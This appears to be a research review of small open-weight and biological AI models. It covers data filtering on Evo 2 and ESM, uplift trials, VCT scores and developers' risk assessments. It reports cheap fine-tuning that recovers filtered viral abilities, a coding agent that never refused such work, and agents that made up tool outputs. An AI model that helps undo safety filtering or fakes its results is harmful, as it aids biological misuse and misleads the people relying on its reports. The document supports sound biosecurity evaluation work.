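A small specialised model can do well because it does not also have to store grammar or unrelated subjects such as history. Its training data often limits it more than its size does. *ViroBench* (2026) tested 66 models of genetic sequences on tasks involving viruses and found that the variety of organisms in the training data mattered more than the number of parameters. Training a small model on more varied data improved its performance by 67.5%.

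The data can also cost far more than the model. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, 2026) estimates that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost $50,000 on current hardware. The public database of protein structures it was trained on took decades and about $12 billion to build. Once such a database exists, a small team can use it to train a competitive model. Three graduate students took four months to build an open model that matched the accuracy of AlphaFold 2's successor.

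### Leaving out hazardous organisms

Some developers have tried to limit misuse by leaving data on hazardous organisms out of training. The developers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without many viral proteins. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) reports that these exclusions made both models worse at tasks involving viruses.

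Such precautions are rare. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in only 1.4% of the models it surveyed, excluding large general-purpose language models. Many of the models without them may not need any. A tool that sorts microscope images, for example, poses little danger.

#### What BioRiskEval found

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests to check whether this kind of filtering remains effective, and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2. The tests measure how well a model predicts the genomes of viruses that infect humans, ranks mutations by their measured effects, and predicts the deadliness of influenza strains in mice. The results of the last two tests are correlations.

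| Ability | Evo 2 as released | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting virus genomes | Poor | Recovered for close relatives of the viruses in the new training data, but only partly or not at all for more distant ones |
| Ranking mutations, from the model's own scores | 0.034 | 0.164 |
| Ranking mutations, from its internal signals | 0.159 | Almost unchanged |
| Predicting deadliness, from its internal signals | 0.46 | About 5% higher |

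The further training behind the rise from 0.034 to 0.164 took about 29 hours of graphics-card time. It brought Evo 2 close to ESM-2, whose developers had not filtered viruses out of its training data. But Evo 2 had much of the ability before the further training. Wei and colleagues got nearly the same result without changing the model, by fitting a simple statistical formula to its internal signals.

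This differs from *Deep Ignorance*, where the filtered language models seemed to have little knowledge to recover. One likely reason is that viruses use the same genetic code as their hosts, and their proteins fold by the same physics. A model can so learn something about viral proteins from other organisms, whereas a language model can't work out an isolated fact from a textbook on another subject.

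The recovered abilities were weak. A correlation of 0.164 leaves almost all the differences between mutations unexplained, and ESM-2 is one of the poorer protein models on viruses. The influenza correlation was higher, at 0.46, but it still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in deadliness. It is also the best result from any of the model's layers, and choosing the best layer inflates the figure. Wei and colleagues say that the abilities they found are limited and "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes".

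They also ran the internal-signal tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model of similar size that was not trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2 scored 53% higher on ranking mutations and 77% higher on predicting deadliness, which implies that Llama's correlation on deadliness was about 0.26. This suggests that part of Evo 2's score came from simple similarities between strains. The rest of its score is direct evidence that a specialised model can hold knowledge that a general model of similar size lacks.

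#### Pairs of models with and without viruses

Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered copy of Evo 2, so they could not measure how much the filtering had weakened it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, compared filtered and unfiltered models in October 2026. They trained models of the ESM-2 design with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the available proteins and some without viral ones.

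Filtering worked as intended, and better on larger models. At 3 billion parameters, it lowered the average correlation for mutations in viral proteins by 0.124 and left the results for other proteins almost unchanged. But most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and for several others the filter made little or no measurable difference.

Training on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance at every size. The computing cost rose with model size but never exceeded about $80, assuming the user already had the data and knew how to train a model. At that price, filtering alone would not stop a determined user. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so the exact trend with size is uncertain.

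More encouragingly, their models became good at predicting a family of viruses only after training on data from that family. This suggests that restricting access to data could work where filtering a model does not. It is too late to restrict sequences that are already public. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes controls on a narrow set of new data, sorted into tiers by risk.

### What the user still has to do

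A person without training can use a chatbot, but biological tools are much harder to use. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, users often have to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write their own scripts, interpret technical outputs and connect several tools together. This takes knowledge of both biology and computing. Evo 2, for example, returns strings of letters and probabilities, with no indication of what a beginner should do with them.

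The outputs are also only predictions. *ViroBench* found that a model could assign a high probability to a sequence that was not biologically functional. Researchers who design proteins with these tools therefore make and test the proteins in a laboratory, and many of the obstacles to misuse arise during that work.

BioRiskEval and the study by Maiwald and colleagues tested how well models predict and did not test whether they can design. A model that can rank known mutations may help a designer sort candidates, but this ability does not show that the model can produce a working design with a chosen property. Righetti and colleagues judge that the risk from Evo 2 is most likely low even after further training on viruses, because other public models already outperform it.

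### Can a language model stand in for the expert?

An agent is a language model that runs software, reads the results and decides what to do next. Righetti and colleagues argue that agents are blurring the division between language models, which were thought mainly to help beginners by explaining biology, and specialised models, which were thought mainly to help experts design things. They reason that an agent can operate a specialised tool for someone who does not understand it, and can also help that person modify the tool or build a new one. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) likewise reports that coding agents have lowered the barriers to computational biology.

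Their own evidence is a single case. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent to repeat an earlier experiment in which experts further trained Evo 2 on viruses. It took a weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused. The model got better at predicting the viruses it had trained on, but its improvement on other viruses was not statistically significant. The test did not compare this with someone working without an agent, and Lukosiute could use published code that the original team lacked. The case shows only that someone with AI expertise can do this without knowing biology.

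RAND tested a wider range of models in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). Many of the seven leading models scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but they did worse when the question described a realistic project. The models could operate two tools, but not reliably, and they often failed because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail did not consistently help, partly because it did not address the mistakes they were making.

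#### Comparing agents with human experts

In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues compared agents with 11 human experts on three stages of a protein-design project. The experts worked under time limits and without AI assistance. Seven of the 15 models refused every task. The table shows average scores out of 1 for the experts and four of the other models, excluding refusals.

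| | Writing a plan | Running the design tool | Choosing the best designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The two strongest models roughly matched the experts or beat them, but were much less reliable over a whole project. Cai and colleagues split the work that follows planning into eight steps, and only Gemini 3 Pro completed each step perfectly at least once in ten attempts. Multiplying its success rates gives about a 3% chance of getting all eight right in a row. That estimate applies only if someone has installed the tools and corrected any mistakes between steps, as the researchers did.

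Newer models may do better. In *DRYLAB-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 newer models to propose hazardous changes to proteins, and scored the proposals against existing laboratory measurements. On a scale where 0 is the average measured change and 1 is one standard deviation above it, the models averaged 0.36 without tools and 0.48 with them. Tools raised the share of proposals in the most hazardous tenth only from 21.4% to 23.5%, where guessing would be expected to give 10%.

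Models that started with lower scores tended to gain more, but they also had more room to improve. This is weak evidence that small models would gain more, because all 15 models were leading systems. The models also had several attempts when they used tools, and Wang and colleagues could not reliably separate the benefit of the tools from that of the extra attempts.

#### Has a small language model done this?

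No published test seems to have shown a small language model operating these tools. The smallest open-weight model that Cai and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-120b, is not small, and it scored almost zero on both hands-on tasks.

Its failure does not seem to have come from a lack of knowledge. It wrote the best plan of any model and scored highest on identifying which parts of a protein must stay unchanged, apparently from memory. Several models made up a tool's output instead of running the tool, or stopped before they had finished. In *VibeProteinBench* (2026), another test of protein design, a stronger agent stood out by keeping track of the task and checking its requirements before submitting an answer, not by its choice of tools.

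Small language models have improved quickly at operating software, as Gemma's scores on the simulated shop show, so a recent one might do better than gpt-oss-120b. But an attacker could also have a larger agent operate the small specialised model. In the few attempts where DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger open-weight model, did not stop early, it averaged 0.97 on running the design tool, about the same as the experts who had used such tools before.

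## Is missing knowledge what stops a would-be attacker?

Missing knowledge is one of several obstacles, and it matters more for some parts of the work than others. In one controlled trial, leading AI models greatly improved beginners' answers to difficult biology problems, but in another they did not significantly increase the number of beginners who completed a set of laboratory tasks. No independent trial seems to have measured what a small model would add on its own.

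### What the work takes besides facts

Making mature cheese is a harmless example of a task that takes more than facts. A beginner can read the recipe in ten minutes, but then has to plan months of work, find good milk and cultures, learn to handle the curd, work out why a batch went wrong, and keep going after throwing some cheese away. A model could draft the plan and suggest why a batch failed, but it could not supply the milk or do the manual work.

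Misuse of biology or chemistry also takes planning, materials, laboratory skill, troubleshooting, persistence and secrecy. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a review led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, describes access to information as an early step in a long process. It cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. That figure does not show how many others could learn to do the work.

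The stages also have to fit together. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that each stage needs different expertise and that a project can fail at any of them. Studies that look only at the early stages therefore miss many of the difficulties.

A model could help an attacker with planning and troubleshooting, because both consist largely of reading, reasoning and writing. Text cannot directly supply materials or manual skill, and it is still unclear how much written advice can speed up learning the skill.

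### Can laboratory skill be put into words?

Researchers disagree about how much of a biologist's tacit knowledge can be written down, and whether a beginner could use the written version. In cheesemaking, a written instruction can replace some of this knowledge. An experienced cheesemaker can feel when the curd is ready to cut, but a beginner can be told to push in a knife and check whether the curd splits cleanly.

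Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that the most important parts of the knowledge needed to make a weapon cannot be passed on in writing. In the Soviet weapons programme, production plants received detailed instructions and samples from the institute that had designed a weapon, but their staff could not make it without the designers' help. One plant took five years to make the weapon, even though a team from the institute came to work there. The instructions left gaps, and the staff had to adapt them to local equipment and conditions.

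In this account, some tacit knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not realise they have it. Some exists only in a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and the senses, which people train by working with a mentor.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Brent and McKelvey break technical projects down into elements that a model can describe in words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their work, explains that they define tacit knowledge as what people cannot easily articulate, so anything a model can explain is no longer tacit.

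Brent and McKelvey cite, as part of their evidence, the case of Anders Breivik, a Norwegian extremist who built a bomb without any scientific training. He learned from online sources, solved unexpected problems and kept detailed notes. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about a laboratory procedure in virology and judged the models' guidance accurate. One, Llama 3.1 405B, has open weights, but none of the three is small.

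Neither piece of evidence shows that a model would determine whether an attacker succeeds. Breivik carried out his attack without one, which suggests that public information and persistence were enough in his case and that a model would have added less. His is also a single successful case, and people who try something similar and fail may leave no record. The conversations show what the models could explain, but nobody carried out the instructions, so we don't know what a beginner could do with them.

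Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even correct instructions do not give someone skill, and that a beginner cannot tell when the instructions are wrong. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) take the opposing view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is weak protection.

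If they are right, the Soviet example overstates what a small project needs, because it involved industrial-scale production. It is still strong evidence that instructions alone are not enough for a large programme. For basic techniques, watching beginners try them provides better evidence.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

Exam questions about biological facts, such as those in WMDP, leave out much of what laboratory workers do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* gives this as a reason for building the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which focuses on working out why experiments fail. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover practical virology but exclude overtly hazardous material.

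Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it identifies all the true ones and no others. This makes guessing hard. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would be right one time in 16 on a question with four statements, and one time in 1,024 on a question with ten.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test.

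The experts can be good at their jobs and still score low on this test, because they had 15 to 30 minutes per question, could not ask colleagues, and got no credit for a nearly right answer. In a laboratory, they could run another experiment to find the answer. A model that doubles their score is therefore very good at written troubleshooting, but not necessarily twice as useful in laboratory work.

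When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, it used a different test of tacit knowledge, with multiple-choice questions about things people normally learn by trying a procedure or asking someone who has. All the models OpenAI tested scored above 63%, a level only the top fifth of experts with doctorates reached, but below the 80% that experts achieved by consensus. Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that AI systems can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. However, a written test can cover only the tacit knowledge that somebody has put into words, so none of these scores measures manual skill.

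#### Scores for small models

No one seems to have published a VCT score for a small open-weight model. SecureBio's public dashboard shows results from more than a dozen measures, but its announcement mentions scores only for frontier models from nine companies.

The closest available result comes from BioLP-Bench, which tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B, a small reasoning model, scored 21.6%. Other open-weight models scored below 20%, while the best models overall did better than human experts. This suggests that a small model in mid-2025 would have been unreliable at troubleshooting. Small models have since become much better at scientific reasoning, so the result may be out of date.

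### What happened when people used the models

Peppin and colleagues reviewed two early uplift trials in which people wrote plans with or without access to a model. Neither the RAND trial, with 45 participants, nor the OpenAI trial, with 100, found a statistically significant difference between having access to a model and using the internet alone. An earlier classroom study had suggested that models would help, but it had no comparison group.

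Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence was immature and that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. The first conclusion is easier to defend, because a small trial can miss a real effect and these trials used models from 2024 or earlier. They acknowledge that more capable models could change their assessment. Most of the group worked for universities or other organisations, but some worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop language models and have a commercial interest in the answer.

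Three more trials appeared in 2026. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested beginners on written and computer-based problems (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues asked non-experts to write plans for fictional attacks (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested beginners in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In all three, the comparison group could use the internet but no language model.

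| Trial | Participants | Work | Models | Result with models, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners | Biology problems on paper and computer | Mainly leading commercial models | Accuracy of over 17%, against about 5% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Written plans, never carried out | One unreleased frontier model | No material uplift in biology, chemistry or nuclear scenarios, but some in radiological ones |
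| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Laboratory tasks | Leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% |

None of the three separately reports an effect for a small model. The developer Reflection's report on its Beam model, which the next section covers, also includes an uplift trial.

#### Written problems and plans

The trial by Zhang and colleagues, who worked mainly at Scale AI and SecureBio, gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, usually did one task each, either with or without models.

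Zhang and colleagues report that models made beginners 4.16 times more accurate. This figure is a ratio of odds, meaning right answers relative to wrong ones. The share of answers that were right was closer to three and a half times as high with models. On the VCT, beginners scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, which is no better than guessing might achieve.

The table compares those beginners with experts on three SecureBio tests and adds GPT-5.5's later scores. One of the tests is the VCT, and the other two use the same format but cover general molecular biology and selected human pathogens.

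| SecureBio test | Beginners with models, 2025 | Experts with internet | GPT-5.5 alone, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 28% | 22% | 52% |
| Human pathogens | 41% | 31% | 65% |
| Molecular biology | 25% | 33% | 56% |

Even in 2025, models working alone often did better than beginners using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, about twice the score of beginners with models. Some beginners evidently did not ask the right questions or rejected good answers.

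The models gave no advantage on a long virology design problem, where beginners scored 53% with models and 58% without. Both groups had received the main scientific paper on the subject, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants had to interpret a paper rather than find one. That would fit O'Brien and colleagues' objection that a person who has the right document may not need a model to read it. But the result is only weak support for the objection, because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

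Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, used a stricter test. Experts scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used a model. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one.

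Only the radiological plans met that standard. Gupta and colleagues report that further training and filters brought the model back below the threshold before its wider release. In chemistry, the model helped people revise the operational parts of their plans but did not improve the science. The model gave the least uplift in biology, although experts judged that 19% of the model-assisted plans in that field contained expert-level instruction.

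The two trials' biology results are consistent. Zhang and colleagues mostly used problems with a definite answer, which a model can often supply. A plan needs many compatible decisions, and people with some relevant education can find much of the background online. A modest improvement would also go undetected under the high threshold.

#### Laboratory work

The laboratory trial was the largest of its kind. Hong and colleagues, at the research organisation Active Site, note that earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants. In the summer of 2025, they gave 77 beginners access to AI models and the internet, and 76 others access to the internet alone. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked on three core tasks and two others, which together model a common virology workflow.

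The participants received no laboratory training except in safety. They had to choose their own methods and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Four people with access to AI models completed all three core tasks, as did five people without access.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the actual rates, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

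Other results point to a small benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the group with models than in the group without them. In a task that involved growing human cells, 69% of the group with models succeeded, against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes no effect and even a slight reduction in success, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely.

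The comparison group's success is just as relevant to the dispute over tacit knowledge. Growing cells takes clean technique and the ability to recognize whether the cells look healthy, which students traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the beginners succeeded with only the internet to guide them. This supports the view that people can learn some hands-on skills without a teacher, and it leaves less for a model to add. However, very few participants completed the core tasks, even with supplies, equipment and weeks of time, which supports the other side.

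#### Was it skill or bad advice?

Limited manual skill held participants back, but so did the models' errors. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. People with models ordered their first materials sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a movement or a healthy cell looks like.

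In November 2026, a team from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models' advice was often wrong and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also reported that newer models give more accurate advice on the same work, so the trial may understate what leading models could do for beginners now.

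This finding changes what the trial implies for small models. If manual skill had been the only obstacle, small and large models would both have been of little use. If bad advice was also an obstacle, better knowledge or reasoning would have helped, and a small model that gives worse advice would help less. The new analysis therefore makes leading models look more worrying, but it also supports the idea that a small model's weaknesses limit its use.

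The trial does not show that those weaknesses are mainly a lack of facts, because it did not separate errors of memory from errors of reasoning. To choose the right pieces of DNA for a task, a model has to analyse sequences and check that they fit together, as well as recall facts. Small models have improved much more at reasoning than at recall, and a user can supply reference documents.

The trial left out several obstacles that an attacker would face, because Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), says it is unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effects of AI outside the laboratory. People may learn to use models better over time, and others may build tools that make them more helpful. The trial also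 covered only beginners. METR expects trials of expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

### Could a weak model hold a beginner back?

A confident wrong answer can hinder a beginner more than no answer. Suppose a project has ten steps and a model advises on each one. If its advice is right 95% of the time, all ten answers will be right in about 60% of projects. If it is right 80% of the time, that falls to about 11%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the user never corrects one, so it exaggerates the problem for users who learn from failed attempts.

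A beginner has to notice a model's error before they can correct it. If told to use an absurd quantity, they might follow the advice, fail, and blame their own technique. Asking the model again may not help. When SecureBio's experts questioned a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 about a paper it had misread, it repeated its false conclusion until they pointed out the mistake. Asking again may help even less with small models, since Li found that Google's smaller Gemma models almost always gave a wrong answer to an obscure question instead of responding "I don't know."

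Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading answers might deter misuse better than refusals do, because a refusal prompts people to look elsewhere while a plausible error wastes their time. If so, a small model's mistakes might offer some accidental protection, but it would be unreliable because a user could check the answers against documents or ask a second model. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 83% of the participants with models tried to verify the models' answers.

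The available evidence does not show that leading models did beginners more harm than good. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, people who were completely certain of an answer were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. Both groups were badly overconfident, but the models did not make this worse. In the laboratory trial, people with models usually got slightly further despite the bad advice.

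A much smaller study hints at the opposite. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), twelve people with graduate training in biology predicted the effects of a hypothetical organism. Those who used models did slightly worse, partly because false statements misled them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

All this evidence comes from models that were among the strongest of their time. A small model would probably make more mistakes, and at some error rate, following its advice would be worse than searching the internet alone. No independent trial appears to have measured that rate. METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million but says most such costs are fixed, so adding another model once the participants are in place would be straightforward.

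## What have risk assessments of small models concluded?

The few developers that have published assessments of small open-weight models seem to agree that releasing them adds little or no biological or chemical risk. They argued that the model had little domain knowledge, that it was no better than models people could already download, or that a more capable model had already passed an assessment. None measured how much a small model helps a person, and most small models have no published assessment.

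### The argument that the model knows little

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) covers models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The company tested the models' knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear hazards with its own multiple-choice questions, and used a similar test from other researchers for chemical hazards. It concluded that their knowledge was "low". Google DeepMind had tested Gemma 2 in the same way in 2024 and reached the same conclusion.

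This conclusion is hard to interpret because Google DeepMind published no scores for these tests. It did not state how many questions it asked, which model sizes it tested, or what it counted as a low score. It did publish detailed scores for Gemma 2 on hacking and persuasion.

Public tests show why the missing numbers matter. Gemma 3 4B scored 63.9% on the WMDP biology questions in the usual format but 38.1% in the strictest one. Only the second score is clearly low. The 27-billion-parameter model would probably do better in both formats.

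A developer could disclose much more without publishing the questions. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of an invented model, Frontier-7B. Its developer claims that the model stays below a named danger threshold, and discloses the number of test prompts (2,400) and the exact version tested, with refusals relaxed and other safeguards switched off. A panel reviews the evidence and publishes its judgement, but the prompts stay confidential.

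Even a well-documented low score would be evidence only that the model knows little. Google DeepMind's questions tested what Gemma 3 could recall, and the company did not report repeating the test with documents or a search tool, or after further training.

#### What changed with Gemma 4

Google DeepMind said it tested Gemma 3's knowledge of these hazards because the model had improved in science. That reason applies more strongly to Gemma 4, whose largest model scored twice as high on GPQA Diamond. But the Gemma 4 report contains no result for biological or chemical knowledge.

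Google DeepMind's published safety results cover content safety, meaning whether a model produces material such as hate speech, sexual content or dangerous instructions. The company reports major improvements in every category and very few violations at any model size, even without safety filters. These results mainly measure how a model responds to forbidden requests, which a user who holds the weights can change. Google DeepMind also says it upheld the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework, so it may have run other tests without publishing them.

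Repeating the Gemma 3 test on Gemma 4 might have added little information. Li's results suggest that recall hardly changed between the two generations, so Gemma 4 could score as low as Gemma 3 did. Reasoning and tool use changed more, but a multiple-choice test of stored facts mostly doesn't measure them.

#### When size replaces the test

Some developers have treated a model's size as a reason not to test it. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, built mainly by Swiss public institutions. The developers left biological weapons out of their manual checks before release because they did not consider these weapons a primary concern for a medium-sized open model. For the weapons they did check, they judged that the models' answers added nothing to what was already on the web.

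The decision about biology rests on an assumption that a risk assessment is supposed to test. Outsiders are at least well placed to check it, because Xu and colleagues released the training data and code along with the weights. Anyone can look up which biology texts the models were trained on, which is impossible for Gemma.

### The argument that better models are already available

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses a 32-billion-parameter model built for writing and reasoning about computer code. Meta compared it with gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder, open models with roughly 4 to 15 times as many parameters. Meta concluded that Code World Model performed at or below their level and was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks. It rated the risk as "moderate" under its own framework.

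The table shows the main results as percentages. The expert figures are reference scores from biologists who answered questions in their own specialities.

| Test | Code World Model | Three larger open models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 78.1 | 83.2 to 86.4 | not given |
| WMDP chemistry | 64.6 | 65.9 to 76.5 | not given |
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 32.7 | 38.5 to 47.4 | 33.0 |
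| Work with human pathogens | 31.2 | 33.2 to 48.1 | 31.0 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 23.8 | 25.7 to 40.7 | 22.0 |
| Finding mistakes in procedures (BioLP-Bench) | 17.7 | 12.5 to 25.0 | not given |

Meta's comparison mostly holds up, except on BioLP-Bench, where Code World Model beat Qwen3-Coder by about five points with a fifteenth of the parameters. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

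In the same table, however, a small model built for programming roughly matched human experts on three tests of laboratory troubleshooting, including the Virology Capabilities Test, for which scores from small open-weight models are otherwise hard to find. Each score has an uncertainty of 6 to 8 points, and written answers do not measure manual skill. Still, Meta's results do not fit the claim that small models know too little to matter for misuse risk.

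Meta also tested the models on questions whose answers usually appear in one specific scientific paper. In one version, the models had to write their own search queries for a collection that contained the right papers. The search tool raised scores dramatically, and with it Code World Model did about as well as Qwen3-Coder. Meta warns that good tools can hide differences between models. Those differences would also matter less to an attacker with the same tools.

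Meta did not train Code World Model further to make it more dangerous, assuming that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It said it planned to explore such training in future. Refusals probably hid little of the model's biology knowledge, because it refused hardly any of the biology questions. But the assessment does not show how much the model could have gained from training on biology and browsing together, as in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss.

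There is much less evidence on chemistry than on biology. Meta ran many biology tests, including two sets of private questions about work with harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms, but for chemistry it reported only the WMDP score.

#### What a fuller assessment contains

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) makes the same argument with more evidence. Beam has 501 billion parameters, so it is not small, but developers of small models could assess their models in the same way.

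Reflection AI rated Beam's biological and chemical risk as "Limited". Under its framework, this means the model neither materially shifts the balance between attackers and defenders nor adds materially to the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The company compared Beam with 12 other open models on written biology tests and multi-step computer tasks. In its tests, Beam also refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests and answered 97.2% of harmless ones.

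Outside firms also tested the model. Two spent 1,500 hours looking for many kinds of harmful answers. A third used an automated attacker, which got operational help from Beam in fewer than half of the biology and chemistry scenarios it tried.

On the WMDP chemistry questions, Beam scored 62.4%, slightly below Code World Model's 64.6%, despite having almost 16 times as many parameters. This may be because the two models were tested differently. Reflection AI recorded which answer letter Beam rated most probable, while Meta let Code World Model reason before answering. Scores from different developers' reports are therefore a poor way to rank models, even when the questions are the same.

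#### The Beam trial

Reflection AI also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no background in science or engineering and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model. Aliases concealed which model each person was using.

Each participant had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic influenza virus, with only the assigned model for help. The virus was a known threat that scientists had already reconstructed and described. Participants did no laboratory work. An expert marked the plans against 14 weighted pass-or-fail criteria, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far each plan successfully got through the stages in order.

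| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | about 4 | 56 |

One person accounts for about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Without that person, the group's mean would fall from 6.6 to about 1.1. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and concludes that neither model offers beginners material uplift.

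That conclusion goes too far. The trial compared two models but had no group working without AI, so it could not measure uplift from either. It does suggest that most beginners can't write a good plan in five hours with these models. But misuse takes only one capable person, so the participant who scored 56 may matter more than the 17 who scored zero. None of the ten Beam users scored that high, but this is weak reassurance because it is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in four.

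Beam's refusals may explain part of the difference. Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9% of the high-risk biology requests, about half of Beam's rate. If Beam also refused its trial participants more often, their scores would understate what the model could do once someone had altered it to comply.

A company that releases small models should be able to run a trial of this size. The trial would be more informative if it added a third group that had only the internet and used a version of the model that did not refuse. It would also need far more than ten people in each group to detect rare successes.

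### The argument that a larger model has passed

Google DeepMind's rule of thumb is that thorough tests of a more capable model often give enough assurance about less capable ones. It therefore ran a shorter set of tests on Gemma 3 and reserved in-depth assessments for models that might pose a heightened risk. Meta used similar reasoning in 2024 for the Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. It had already run chemical and biological uplift tests on much larger Llama 3.1 models and decided that the results also applied to the small ones. OpenAI's worst-case tests likewise covered only the larger gpt-oss model.

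This inference is sound if the larger model is at least as good at everything an attacker would need, and if the testers tried as hard to bring out its abilities as an attacker would with the smaller one. The first condition often holds within a single generation of models. For example, the four Gemma 3 models, from smallest to largest, scored 19.2%, 30.8%, 40.9% and 42.4% on GPQA Diamond.

But larger models are not always more capable. Gemma 4 12B beat Gemma 4 26B on the simulated telephone company's tasks and on a difficult test of operating a computer through typed commands, where it scored 18% against 14%. The larger model uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time, which may explain its lower scores. A finding that the larger model posed little risk would not have shown the same for the smaller one in work that depends on using software.

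The inference is also unreliable from one generation to the next, because small models improve. Even the smallest Gemma 4 model slightly outscored Gemma 3 27B on GPQA Diamond. A developer that relied on tests of the previous generation's largest model could miss such progress.

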